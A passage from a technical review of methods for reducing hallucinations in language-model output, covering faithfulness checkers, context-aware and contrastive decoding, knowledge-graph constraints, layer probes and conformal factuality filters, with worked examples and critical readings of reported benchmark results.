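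A filter that deleted every flagged sentence would therefore remove a lot of good text. The penalty does less damage because it only changes the relative odds of the model's candidate words. If the checker wrongly gives the correct year, "1937", a $p$ of 0.45, its probability falls from 30% to 14%, but it can still appear. If the checker gives every candidate the same low $p$, their order stays the same and the model can keep writing, whereas a veto would leave no words to choose from.

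The checker can be useful without catching every error. Suppose it gives "1936" a $p$ of 0.3 half the time and misses the error the other half. A model that samples its words would then write the wrong year about 26% of the time instead of 50%. The model has a good alternative here, as it often does when the source contains the answer. When the source doesn't contain it, lowering the probability of one invented year may only lead the model to invent another, unless the checker gives that one a low $p$ too.

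Harary and colleagues examined 60 of the checker's mistakes by hand, 30 missed errors and 30 false alarms. In 10 of the missed errors, the prefix merely resembled the wording of the source. In 13 of the false alarms, the prefix followed from the source only by inference, and in another 4 it was a paraphrase. Only five mistakes, one missed error and four false alarms, occurred because the prefix was too short to judge. A checker that makes these mistakes will tend to favour copying over rewording and to discourage inferences, including correct ones.

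One of the paper's own success stories illustrates this. According to the source article, the footballer Pidgeley had made 260 appearances, "had been playing" for Leatherhead and could soon make his debut for Forest Green Rovers. The unfiltered summary said that he currently played for Forest Green, which Harary and colleagues count as a hallucination because the article never states it. The filtered summary calls him a "Leatherhead player", but his possible debut makes the unfiltered version more plausible. The filtered summary also gives him "over 260 league appearances", although neither "over" nor "league" appears in the article.

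### Amplifying the source without a checker

Context-aware decoding needs no judgment of faithfulness at all. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the same model twice at each step, once with the source and once without it, and combine the two sets of logits:

$$(1+\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{with}} - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{without}}$$

This adjustment favours tokens that become more probable when the model can see the source. Suppose the model gives "1936", "1937" and "the" probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 without the source, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with it. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, the setting for summaries, the adjusted probabilities are about 0.37, 0.45 and 0.18. The correct year, 1937, becomes the most probable token because the source tripled its probability.

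The method raised a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score on XSum from 53.5 to 73.4 on FactKB, a trained scorer of factual consistency. Two Flan-T5 models, which had been trained to follow instructions, gained only 4 to 5 points. The comparison in the table above may be unfair to the method because Harary and colleagues chose its words by random sampling, which Wan and colleagues had found to be the least faithful of the common decoding methods. The 13.3 seconds is also surprisingly long for a method that in principle only doubles the number of model passes.

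Amplifying the source can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, tested context-aware decoding on question answering with six models. It gained 7.8 points when the passage contradicted what a model had memorized, but lost 2.1 points on ordinary passages, which are closer to most news summarization. On the ordinary passages, it got wrong 7.1% of the questions that plain sampling answered correctly. Their own version makes two separate comparisons, one with a prompt that tells the model to ignore the passage and one with an unrelated passage. It gained 7.2 points on passages that contradicted the model's memory and 0.8 on ordinary ones.

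Other methods directly raise the scores of words from the source. With a Mistral model on XSum, *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) reached 56.0 on FactKB, compared with 39.2 for context-aware decoding, but overlapped less with the reference summaries. The two methods scored almost the same on CNN/Daily Mail. *BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) adds a fixed bonus to any token that appears in the source right after the token just generated. If the source contains "in 1937", then "1937" gets the bonus after "in". This needs only a table lookup, but if the source also says that workers repainted a bridge in 1936, then "1936" gets the same bonus, even where 1937 is the correct year.

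Human raters compared 50 pairs of summaries from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They judged the BLooP summary more faithful in 9 pairs, less faithful in 4 and equally faithful in the rest. Iyer and Caragea call this a significant improvement, but a 9-to-4 split could easily be due to chance.

### How far to trust the scores

All of the PrefixNLI results for finished summaries come from automatic measures. The main one, MiniCheck, is an entailment model, and so is the checker that guided the writing. They are separate models but may make the same mistakes, and a search that avoids wording the checker rejects can produce summaries that MiniCheck scores highly for reasons other than faithfulness to the source.

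Wan and colleagues' results show how misleading it can be to evaluate a method with the same metric it uses to choose summaries. One of their methods chose among finished summaries using a combined score that included FactCC. On XSum, it raised the FactCC score from 23.0 to 40.1, but the share of summaries that people judged error-free rose by only 6 points. Lookahead, which did not use FactCC, left the FactCC score almost unchanged at 23.4, but the share judged error-free rose by 13 points, so relying on FactCC would have meant choosing the worse method.

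In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested such measures by adding phrases without factual content, such as "the document discusses", to summaries. The phrases raised scores from several trained checkers, including an earlier and smaller MiniCheck, by about as much as a real correction did. In an extreme case, MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49. There is no particular reason to expect a summarizer guided by PrefixNLI to add such phrases, but the result shows that these scores depend on more than whether the source supports the text.

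This trick did not work on a prompted GPT model, so the GPT-4.1 ratings are useful as a second opinion. But Ramprasad and Wallace found that when they altered the source to contradict well-known facts, the GPT model preferred a true but unsupported summary to a supported one in about 3% of cases, up from 0.2% with unaltered sources. The ratings are also not fully independent of the filter, because GPT-4 supplied the filter's training examples. For the 8B model, the ratings rose from 3.63 to 3.84 on XSum, which supports the gain there. The rise on CNN/Daily Mail, from 3.87 to 3.90, is too small to distinguish from noise.

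Human evaluations therefore support full-draft lookahead more strongly than the prefix check, even though the prefix check scores higher and takes far less compute. A blind comparison of a few hundred filtered and unfiltered summaries would resolve most of the doubt.

### Training on the filtered summaries

Lookahead is too slow for most uses, but a developer can run it once and train on the results. Wan and colleagues generated summaries with lookahead, then trained a fresh copy of BART on both these and the original reference summaries. The new model decodes greedily, without any check. It took 0.49 seconds per summary, compared with 3.00 for lookahead and 0.39 for the ordinary greedy model.

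The trained model kept a little more than half of lookahead's improvement over ordinary greedy decoding. On XSum, the error rate measured by DAE, a trained error detector, was 65.4% for greedy decoding, 52.5% for lookahead and 58.0% for the trained model.

Wan and colleagues repeated the process, using each new model to write the training summaries for the next. They did this with their method that ranks finished summaries, which needs less computation than lookahead. After five rounds the DAE error rate fell to 45.9%, lower than with lookahead itself. Overlap with the reference summaries fell from 36.6 after the first round to 33.6 after the fifth. Some of that decline is harmless, since XSum's references contain many unsupported details, but some of it may be lost content. The human raters did not assess any of the retrained models.

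Training also passes on the checker's mistakes, because the new model learns from every bad summary the checker approved. Once the filter is gone, nothing stops an error in the summary of a particular article. Developers can reduce that risk by running a filter that needs little compute on the retrained model's output. Harary and colleagues propose another combination, not yet tested, in which the prefix scores serve as rewards during training. The model would then learn which word introduced an error, instead of only that the finished summary contained one.

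## Checking facts without a source text

If someone asks a chatbot when the bridge opened and supplies no article, an entailment model has nothing to compare the answer with, so a filter needs other evidence of what is true. Researchers have tried using a knowledge base, which is a store of facts that software can look up. They have also tried using the chatbot's internal activity, on the theory that it looks different when the chatbot recalls a fact than when it makes one up.

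### An oracle that approves tokens

Alpay and Alakkad (2025), in *Truth-Aware Decoding*, describe the knowledge-base approach in its purest form. They assume an oracle, a checker that takes a prefix and a candidate token, consults the knowledge base and returns true or false. Their basic decoder always writes the most probable token that the oracle approves, and stops if there is none. A second version can also abstain. At each step it works as follows:

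1. Find the approved tokens and add up the model's probabilities for them. The sum is the safe mass.
2. If no token is approved or the safe mass is below a threshold, retrieve more documents, update the oracle with them and repeat the step.
3. If retrieval brings no improvement, abstain.
4. Otherwise, write the most probable approved token.

The safe mass is the same quantity as $Z$ in the section on grammar checks.

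Suppose the model gives the usual probabilities of 0.5 for "1936", 0.3 for "1937" and 0.2 for "the", and the knowledge base gives 1937. The oracle rejects "1936", which leaves a safe mass of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, the decoder writes "1937". With a threshold of 0.6, it retrieves more documents, but these update only the oracle, not the model's probabilities. The safe mass cannot rise above 0.5 while the oracle correctly rejects "1936", so the decoder abstains even though the knowledge base contains the answer. A high threshold therefore makes the decoder abstain in exactly the cases where the filter would have corrected the model.

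Alpay and Alakkad's main theorem is that a sound oracle keeps every output consistent with the knowledge base. An oracle is sound if adding a token it approves to a consistent prefix always gives another consistent prefix. The proof is a short induction, because this assumption already contains almost all of the difficulty. Another theorem applies if the oracle is also complete, meaning that it approves every truthful continuation. The output is then at least as probable as any truthful text, up to and including the first token where the two differ. This guarantee does not cover later tokens. Alpay and Alakkad also prove that the decoder can never write a true continuation that the oracle wrongly rejects.

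These guarantees are relative to the knowledge base. If it gives the wrong year, a sound oracle enforces the wrong year.

Building such an oracle is the hard part. In the theorems, the knowledge base is a set of acceptable token sequences, so every prefix is either in it or not. The practical fact checker outlined in the paper instead takes a whole claim, looks up its entities and blocks it if dates or relations conflict with the knowledge base. This leaves open how to judge an unfinished claim such as "The bridge opened in the". The checker also seems to let through any claim on a subject that the knowledge base doesn't cover, such as an invented architect, because there is nothing for the claim to conflict with. Two more checkers, one for mathematics and one for consistency with the earlier text, must also approve each token. If each of the three independently blocked 5% of good tokens,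 together they would block about 14%.

The improvement from 72% to 89% correct on 1,000 prompts in *Truth-Aware Decoding* is a worked numerical example. The paper names no model or dataset and describes no actual run. It also gives illustrative running times of 256 seconds to check every token of a 50,000-word vocabulary over 128 steps, and 7.7 seconds with pruning and batching. The paper is best read as a specification, and evidence on whether a knowledge base helps has to come from other work.

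### Restricting reasoning to a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of two entities and the relation between them, such as (bridge, opened in, 1937). A chain of triples forms a path. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, let a model write only paths that exist in such a graph:

1. Starting from the entities in the question, collect every path of up to two triples.
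2. Write the paths as text, split them into tokens and store them in a prefix tree, a structure that lists which tokens may follow each beginning.
3. Have a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters write ten paths by beam search, with the tree as a mask. After each path, lift the mask and let the model propose an answer.
4. Give the paths and proposed answers to a general model, such as ChatGPT, which writes the final answer without a mask.

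The prefix tree makes the check exact and fast, as a grammar does. On WebQSP, a set of questions about facts in the Freebase knowledge graph, the system gave at least one correct answer to 92.6% of the questions, compared with 59.3% for ChatGPT alone. On CWQ, a harder set that needs longer chains of facts, the figures were 72.7% and 34.7%. The system took an average of 3.6 seconds per WebQSP question, compared with 16.1 seconds for a method that explores the graph through many separate model calls.

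Luo and colleagues describe the result as "zero reasoning hallucination", by which they mean that every path is in the graph. The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) points out that the mask does not cover the proposed answers or the final one. *Decoding on Graphs* (2024) has a similar gap because it applies the mask only while the model is writing a triple, leaving the text between triples unconstrained.

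Even a real path may not justify the answer. For a question about the historian Niall Ferguson's wife, the system found a path from Ferguson to a child and then to the child's other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is correct, but the path shows only that the two have a child together.

The mask also improves accuracy less than one would expect from the headline figures. When Luo and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell on WebQSP but hardly changed on CWQ. However, only 48.1% of the correct answers on CWQ still came with a path that was in the graph. In one WebQSP example, the unmasked model wrote a path that put the American football player JaMarcus Russell's birthplace in Tampa, then correctly answered that he was from Mobile. The mask is therefore useful to someone who wants to inspect the evidence, even where it doesn't improve accuracy.

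Fine-tuning mattered far more. With the same mask but a Llama model that had not been fine-tuned to choose the paths, the system answered 28% of the WebQSP questions correctly, less than half of ChatGPT's score without any paths. All of the chosen paths were in the graph, but many evidently had little to do with the question.

### When the graph lacks the fact

Every large knowledge graph has gaps, and software cannot tell a missing fact from a false one. Li and Song (2026), in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, give a simple proof using two possible worlds that produce the same incomplete graph. A bridge opened in 1937 in one world but not in the other, and the graph has no opening date in either. A rule that uses only the graph must make the same decision in both worlds. If it keeps "1937", it accepts a false claim in one world, and if it rejects "1937", it loses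 a true claim in the other. More computing power or a better search cannot help, because the graph does not contain the missing information.

The losses grow with the length of the path. If the graph contains each needed fact with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a path of two facts is complete 81% of the time and a path of four only 66%.

Li and Song recommend a finite penalty for unsupported claims and a larger one for claims that reliable evidence contradicts. An unsupported claim then stays available while the system looks for more evidence or decides to abstain. However, a penalty alone does not find the right answer. If the graph has no date for the bridge, "1936" and "1937" get the same penalty, and the wrong year is still more probable. *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA* (2026) also uses three verdicts, so that a gap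 in the graph does not count as a violation.

In *Explore-over-Graph*, El Khatib and Difallah (2026) tested how gaps in the graph affect current models by randomly removing 40% of the facts needed to answer each question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two methods, neither of which uses a token mask. In Think-on-Graph, the model chooses which links to follow, one step at a time. Explore-over-Graph, their own method, also guesses missing links from patterns in the rest of the graph and has the model choose among the guesses.

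| Model and test | No graph | Think-on-Graph, complete | Think-on-Graph, 40% removed | Explore-over-Graph, complete | Explore-over-Graph, 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, WebQSP | 76.0 | 76.9 | 63.4 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.5, WebQSP | 79.1 | 86.2 | 78.6 | 87.3 | 83.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, WebQSP | 80.7 | 85.8 | 78.6 | 89.2 | 85.4 |
| GPT-3.5, CWQ | 54.1 | 47.2 | 37.9 | 64.4 | 55.7 |
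| GPT-5.5, CWQ | 74.0 | 78.0 | 74.1 | 80.5 | 75.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, CWQ | 62.8 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 77.6 | 68.8 |

With GPT-5.5, the gaps in the graph removed all the benefit of Think-on-Graph on both tests. GPT-3.5 would have done much better without the graph. A mask would prevent a model from writing the missing step, although a final unmasked model, like the one Luo and colleagues use, could still supply the answer from memory.

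Explore-over-Graph kept some of its advantage in every row, but it does so by accepting predicted links that nobody recorded. A path that contains one is a plausible guess, so the guarantee that made the mask attractive no longer applies. The size of the losses also depends on the test. *MissDiag* (2026) warns that a drop in score combines the effects of the missing evidence, the system's response to it and the way researchers evaluate the answers.

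The graph can also contain wrong facts. If it gives 1936 in error, a strict mask blocks the correct year, and the wrong one appears with a valid path as its evidence. Li and Song suggest weighting each fact by how reliable its source is, which helps only if someone has estimated that reliability well. El Khatib and Difallah removed facts but did not insert false ones, so their figures do not measure this risk.

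### A warning signal from the middle layers

A filter based on internal signals needs no database. DESCAPE, the probe-guided beam search that came up briefly in the section on PINOCCHIO, is a recent example. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and earlier research had traced much of the recall of facts to one component of the middle layers, the feed-forward networks. Ryu and colleagues switched off these networks in seven consecutive layers at a time and measured how far the probability of a known correct answer fell. The drop was largest for layers 12 to 18 in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and for layers 20 to 26 in Mistral. (All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters.)

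For any candidate token $v$, the signal is the difference

$$\delta(v) = \log p(v) - \log p_{\text{off}}(v)$$

where $p_{\text{off}}$ is the probability with those networks switched off. The signal is close to zero for words like "the" and higher for names and numbers. Extremely high values were more common among hallucinated tokens than among others, so Ryu and colleagues treat moderate values as a good sign and extreme values as a warning.

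Computing $\delta$ exactly takes a second pass through the model at every step. They therefore trained a small network, the probe, to estimate it from the model's internal state and the candidate token. The score of a candidate is

$$\log p(v) - 0.5\,\max(0,\ \delta(v) - 3) + 0.3\,\mathbf{1}[0.5 \le \delta(v) < 3]$$

where the last term adds 0.3 if $\delta$ lies between 0.5 and 3, and nothing otherwise.

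Suppose switching off the networks makes "1936" 50 times less probable and "1937" 10 times less probable. Their $\delta$ values are 3.9 and 2.3, so "1936" gets a penalty and "1937" a bonus. Before rescaling, the probability of "1936" falls from 0.5 to 0.32 and that of "1937" rises from 0.3 to 0.40, which puts the correct year ahead. But if "1936" also became only 10 times less probable, both years would get the bonus and the wrong one would stay ahead. The signal measures how much a token depends on certain layers, which is at best indirect evidence of when a bridge opened.

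The beam search ranks prefixes by this combined score instead of by probability alone. It keeps five prefixes, considers 12 candidates for each and leaves out duplicates. It stops once a finished text has a better length-adjusted score than every text still in progress. Stopping then can miss an unfinished text that might have improved later, but in a test on 100 questions it cut the time per token from 56.1 to 27.5 milliseconds with no loss of quality.

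### What the probe achieved

TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. Here, GPT-4o-mini judges whether each answer is truthful and whether it is informative, and the overall score is the product of the two percentages. FActScore splits a generated biography into individual facts and measures the percentage that a reference source supports. The table compares DESCAPE with greedy decoding.

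| Model | TruthfulQA truthful | TruthfulQA informative | TruthfulQA overall | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, greedy | 62.9 | 69.9 | 44.4 | 47.1 |
| Llama 3.1, DESCAPE | 62.0 | 78.2 | 48.5 | 67.2 |
| Mistral, greedy | 66.3 | 62.3 | 41.6 | 47.0 |
| Mistral, DESCAPE | 67.6 | 65.3 | 43.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5, greedy | 65.0 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5, DESCAPE | 66.4 | 62.8 | 42.2 | 40.8 |

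The TruthfulQA gains are small, and for Llama they come entirely from more informative answers, since the share of truthful answers fell slightly. The FActScore gain is large, at 20 points, but is confined to one model. On Mistral and Qwen2.5, ordinary beam search scored slightly higher than DESCAPE.

Ryu and colleagues ran ablations, switching off parts of the method, and the results make it doubtful that the signal explains the 20-point gain. On 100 biographies by Llama, the search scored 57.8 with neither penalty nor bonus, 59.5 with only the bonus, 60.7 with only the penalty and 61.6 with both. The signal therefore added about four points in this test, and most of the 20-point gain may come from other details of the search.

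On 100 TruthfulQA questions, the signal appeared to raise the overall score by more, from 43.6 to 52.8, mostly through the penalty. But a separate run of the same full configuration scored 48.2, and this 4.6-point difference between the two runs is larger than the gain in the main results.

Two further results support this. All three models scored slightly lower on TruthfulQA with the exact signal than with the probe's estimate. Llama's score changed by only half a point when the researchers set its thresholds automatically, at 3.1 and 7.4 instead of 0.5 and 3. Many tokens that had received a penalty would then have received a bonus, which should have changed the score much more if extreme values were a reliable warning.

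DESCAPE took 27.5 milliseconds per token on Llama, compared with 25.0 for greedy decoding and 38.5 for ordinary beam search. It can also make answers longer. On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, Llama's average answer grew from 12 tokens to 44, so each answer probably took about four times as long. Exact matches with the reference answer fell from 10.1% to 1.8%, mainly because of the extra words. The share of responses that contained the right answer somewhere barely changed, from 75.4% to 75.8%.

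Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not distinguish a model that fails to retrieve a fact from one that never learned it. It can help only in the first case, and it cannot abstain in the second.

### Contrasting a model with a weaker copy

Some decoding methods aim at factual accuracy without any yes-or-no test. DoLa, from 2023, compares the model's final prediction with an early one taken from a lower layer, and favours tokens that become more probable in between. The idea is that factual knowledge enters in the higher layers. The score of a token is

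$$\log p_{\text{full}}(v) - \lambda \log p_{\text{weak}}(v)$$

where $p_{\text{weak}}$ is the early prediction and $\lambda$ sets the strength. This resembles context-aware decoding, with a less developed prediction in place of one made without the source.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *PruneCD* that the early prediction often contains almost no information. On 1,000 trivia questions, its average entropy in Llama 3.1 was 11.75, close to the maximum for a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. This means the early prediction gave nearly every token the same probability, so subtracting it from the final scores barely changes their order.

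PruneCD gets its weaker prediction by skipping a few of the model's middle layers. Yu and colleagues removed one layer at a time and chose those whose removal most hurt performance on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. The resulting prediction had an entropy of 2.27, compared with 1.37 for the full model. On average, it shared 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model, while DoLa's early prediction shared 0.43.

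As with context-aware decoding, "1937" can overtake "1936" in the bridge example, provided the skipped layers made "1937" more probable. If those layers had learned the wrong year from a popular website, the contrast would amplify the error.

The next table shows both papers' results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions, scored here by word overlap with the reference answers. Speed is in tokens per second on TruthfulQA, and the two papers used different hardware.

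| Test and method | TruthfulQA truthful | TruthfulQA informative | TruthfulQA overall | TriviaQA | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryu and colleagues: greedy | 62.9 | 69.9 | 44.4 | 54.6 | 40.1 |
| Ryu and colleagues: DoLa | 57.2 | 65.0 | 39.3 | 49.4 | 36.0 |
| Ryu and colleagues: DESCAPE | 62.0 | 78.2 | 48.5 | 55.6 | 36.3 |
| Yu and colleagues: greedy | 88.9 | 42.0 | 37.3 | 66.3 | 35.8 |
| Yu and colleagues: DoLa | 79.1 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 65.4 | 30.8 |
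| Yu and colleagues: PruneCD | 92.8 | 85.2 | 79.0 | 66.5 | 33.7 |

The same model with plain greedy decoding was truthful 63% of the time in one paper and 89% in the other. DoLa lowered the overall score in one paper and raised it in the other. Prompts, judges and settings evidently affect the scores more than most of the methods do, so only comparisons within a paper are very informative.

PruneCD's overall gain of almost 42 points on TruthfulQA is by far the largest. Most of it again comes from informativeness, which doubled, while truthfulness rose by 4 points. Yu and colleagues also used TruthfulQA questions to choose the layers, so the other tests are fairer. The gain was 0.3 points on TriviaQA and 0.5 on Natural Questions. PruneCD helped more with grade-school mathematics, raising accuracy from 77.2% to 81.4%. It may therefore improve the model's answers in general without much improving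 its recall of facts.

### The gains beside those of newer models

A newer model can make a much larger difference than these adjustments. In El Khatib and Difallah's tests without a graph, GPT-5.5 answered 74.0% of CWQ questions correctly, 20 points more than GPT-3.5. The researchers prompted both models to reason step by step, so the gain came from changing the model, but the comparison cannot separate the effects of better training and better reasoning. On WebQSP the gain was only three points.

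GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 still missed between 19% and 37% of the questions without a graph, but this is a poor estimate of how often they are wrong, because a correct answer can be marked wrong when the test's reference answer is incorrect. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) reports a manual check of samples from both tests, in which only 52% of the WebQSP reference answers and 49% of the CWQ reference answers were judged correct.

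The same flaw affects the comparison with a complete graph, but the differences there are large. Explore-over-Graph added 6 to 8 points to GPT-5.5's scores and 8 to 15 points to Claude Opus 4.8's. Nobody has published a comparable test of DESCAPE or PruneCD on models of this class. Both methods need access to a model's layers, so only the developers of a closed model could run such a test on it.

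## Removing doubtful claims under a statistical guarantee

Unlike the fact filters described so far, conformal factuality has a known error rate. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) let the model finish its answer and then delete the claims that seem least reliable. They use labelled examples to determine how much to delete so that, for instance, at least 90% of the filtered answers contain no false claim. The method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns the scores of any model, however crude, into statements with a controlled error rate.

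### Scoring and deleting claims

The procedure has five steps:

1. The model writes a complete answer.
2. A second prompt splits the answer into short claims (which is harder than it sounds, as a later section explains).
3. A scoring function gives each claim a confidence score.
4. Software deletes every claim that scores at or below a threshold.
5. The model merges the remaining claims into prose.

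In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, GPT-4 did all the writing, splitting and merging. The best practical score was based on frequency. GPT-4 wrote five more answers to the same question, and a claim scored higher if more of them supported it. This works when invented details vary between answers, but it misses errors the model makes every time.

Suppose an answer about the bridge makes four claims: it carries two lanes of traffic (score 0.9), it crosses a river (0.8), it opened in 1936 (0.6) and its architect was born nearby (0.4). Only the date is false. The lowest threshold that removes it is 0.6, which also removes the true claim about the architect.

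### Setting the threshold

For each labelled answer, calibration finds the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is correct. This is the score of the highest-scoring false claim, 0.6 in the example. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible value. The final threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these values, with

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled answers, $\alpha$ is the error rate the user accepts, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 answers and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 90.

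The rule works if the old and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent random draws from the same pool of questions satisfy this assumption. Consider the value for the answer to a hundredth question. Without ties, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. If it is, it is no higher than the threshold, and the filter removes every false claim in the answer. In general, the filtered answer contains no false claims with probability at least $1-\alpha$ and, without ties, at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$.

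A 95% target needs at least 19 labelled answers. With fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$, and the guarantee holds only if the method deletes every claim.

The guarantee would hold even if the scores were random, but the filter would then have to delete far more true claims to get rid of the false ones. A better checker therefore preserves more of the text, while the labelled examples control how often the remaining text contains an error.

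### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to whole answers, so it is stricter than a target for single claims. If each of ten claims in an answer is independently correct 99% of the time, all ten are correct only about 90% of the time.

The guarantee is also an average over new questions drawn the same way as the calibration questions, so it does not hold for each answer or topic. If nine in ten users ask about famous bridges and the rest about obscure ones, a filter meets a 90% target even if its output is always right about the famous bridges and always wrong about the obscure ones.

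The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so correctness with a particular set can fall below the target. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 answers into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing. Average correctness closely followed the target, but results varied between splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

### Results with GPT-4

The researchers used 50 questions each from FActScore's requests for biographies, Natural Questions, and MATH, a collection of competition problems. They labelled the claims themselves, using Google searches, because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. They counted subjective claims as correct and unverifiable ones as incorrect. The table shows approximate results with frequency scoring.

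| Test | Answers with no false claim, unfiltered | Answers with no false claim, filtered | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25–30% | 80% | half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | a quarter |
| MATH | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

The filter removed about half the claims from most of the biographies, so it was not just deleting everything from the difficult ones. In a biography of a Canadian journalist, it removed his date of birth and award nominations but kept the claims about his career.

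In one MATH problem, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary number $i$. It got one of them wrong and gave the sum as $3i$. The filter removed the wrong step and the wrong total, so the filtered answer ended with the unfinished sum $i + i^{-25} + i$. That line was not in the original answer, so the merging prompt evidently added it. The line is correct, but the guarantee assumes that merging neither adds nor removes claims.

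### Empty answers count as correct

The filtered biography of a Colombian athlete contained only the statement "I'm uncertain about the specific details" and a suggestion to use a search engine. This counts as a success because a text without claims contains no false ones, so a filter could meet any target by deleting everything.

In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) measured how often this happens with current models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 searched Wikipedia up to three times per question before answering. A claim scored highly if it resembled a retrieved passage and the passage resembled the search query that found it. Each test had 60 questions, half of them for calibration, and the researchers averaged the results over 100 random splits.

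The first number in each cell of the table is the percentage of all questions that received a fully supported answer, and the second is the percentage that received an answer with an unsupported claim. The remaining questions received no answer. Both percentages are calculated from the reported averages. HotpotQA questions need several pieces of evidence.

| Model and test | No filter | Target 90% | Target 95% |
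|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 81 / 19 | 71 / 9 | 35 / 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 65 / 35 | 43 / 8 | 15 / 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 85 / 15 | 67 / 8 | 49 / 2 |
| Llama 3.1, HotpotQA | 71 / 29 | 68 / 9 | 36 / 3 |
| Llama 3.1, Natural Questions | 65 / 35 | 42 / 9 | 19 / 2 |
| Llama 3.1, TriviaQA | 67 / 33 | 64 / 10 | 57 / 3 |

At the 95% target on Natural Questions, about 98% of GPT-6 Luna's outputs count as correct, but that includes the 83% that are empty. Only 15% of the questions get a fully supported answer, compared with 65% without the filter.

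On TriviaQA, the filter worked much better for Llama than for GPT-6 Luna. With a 90% target, it cut Llama's faulty answers by 23 percentage points and its good ones by only 3. For GPT-6 Luna, it cut faulty answers by 7 points and good ones by 18. This is probably because GPT-6 Luna's answers tended to be right or wrong as a whole: 88% of its claims and 85% of its complete answers were supported, compared with 86% and 67% for Llama. Deleting claims can fix a faulty answer only if the answer also contains something true. The two models' results are not strictly comparable because each model judged the support for its own claims.

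Removing doubtful claims can leave text that no longer answers the question. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes measuring whether the remaining text contains enough correct information to work out the answer, and counts empty outputs separately. At high factuality targets, every scoring method tested kept few of the true claims.

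Using a larger model to score the claims did not reliably help. An entailment model with 184 million parameters did about as well as language models many times its size. Chen and colleagues report that it used over 100 times less computation. Their estimates for a single pass imply a factor of about 30 compared with gpt-oss-20b, but some of their tests averaged five passes of the language model, which would raise the factor to nearly 150.

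### Guarantees for groups, and better scores

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, let the threshold depend on features of the question and answer, so that the guarantee can hold within chosen groups rather than only on average. They also tune the scores so that the filter keeps more true claims.

The third change lets the target vary between answers. The user asks to keep, say, 70% of the claims, and the software reports the probability that the remaining claims are free of errors. This helps a reader who sees that probability and takes it seriously, but it gives up the fixed error rate that a hospital, for instance, might require.

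*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps the error rate fixed and calibrates a separate threshold for each group. Its method, MACI, combines the confidence scores of three large open models. It then sorts the claims from most to least probable and keeps adding claims until the product of their probabilities would fall below the threshold. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6, the running products are 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.51, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps the first three claims. The calibration value for an answer then depends on several claims instead of one badly scored false claim.

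The next table shows the percentage of claims that each of the three methods keeps on MedLFQA, a set of medical questions with long answers, and WikiBio, a set of biographies. All three use a fixed target here.

| Test and target | Single threshold | Cherian and colleagues | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedLFQA, 80% | 6 | 56 | 71 |
| MedLFQA, 90% | 2 | 31 | 50 |
| MedLFQA, 95% | 1 | 18 | 30 |
| WikiBio, 80% | 2 | 19 | 43 |
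| WikiBio, 90% | 1 | 11 | 25 |
| WikiBio, 95% | 1 | 6 | 13 |

The single threshold is Mohri and Hashimoto's method, which kept about half the claims at an 80% target in their own test on biographies but only 2% here. The two tests used different answers and scores, which evidently matter a great deal, so the gap between the first column and the others may be unusually wide. MACI's lead over the method of Cherian and colleagues is more informative, but even MACI deleted half of the medical claims at a 90% target.

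The experiment also shows that a target can be met on average but missed in some groups. On WikiBio, with an 80% target, the single threshold gave error-free output for 85% of the people with the most-viewed pages but only 74% of those with the least-viewed. On the medical questions, it reached 84% where the risk of false claims was low and 73% where it was high. MACI achieved 80% in the high-risk group. However, separate thresholds need enough labelled answers in every group, and someone has to choose the groups in advance.

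MACI was also faster, scoring and filtering 500 biographies in about 10 minutes, compared with 27 for the method of Cherian and colleagues, which relies on repeated sampling.

### When new questions differ from the labelled ones

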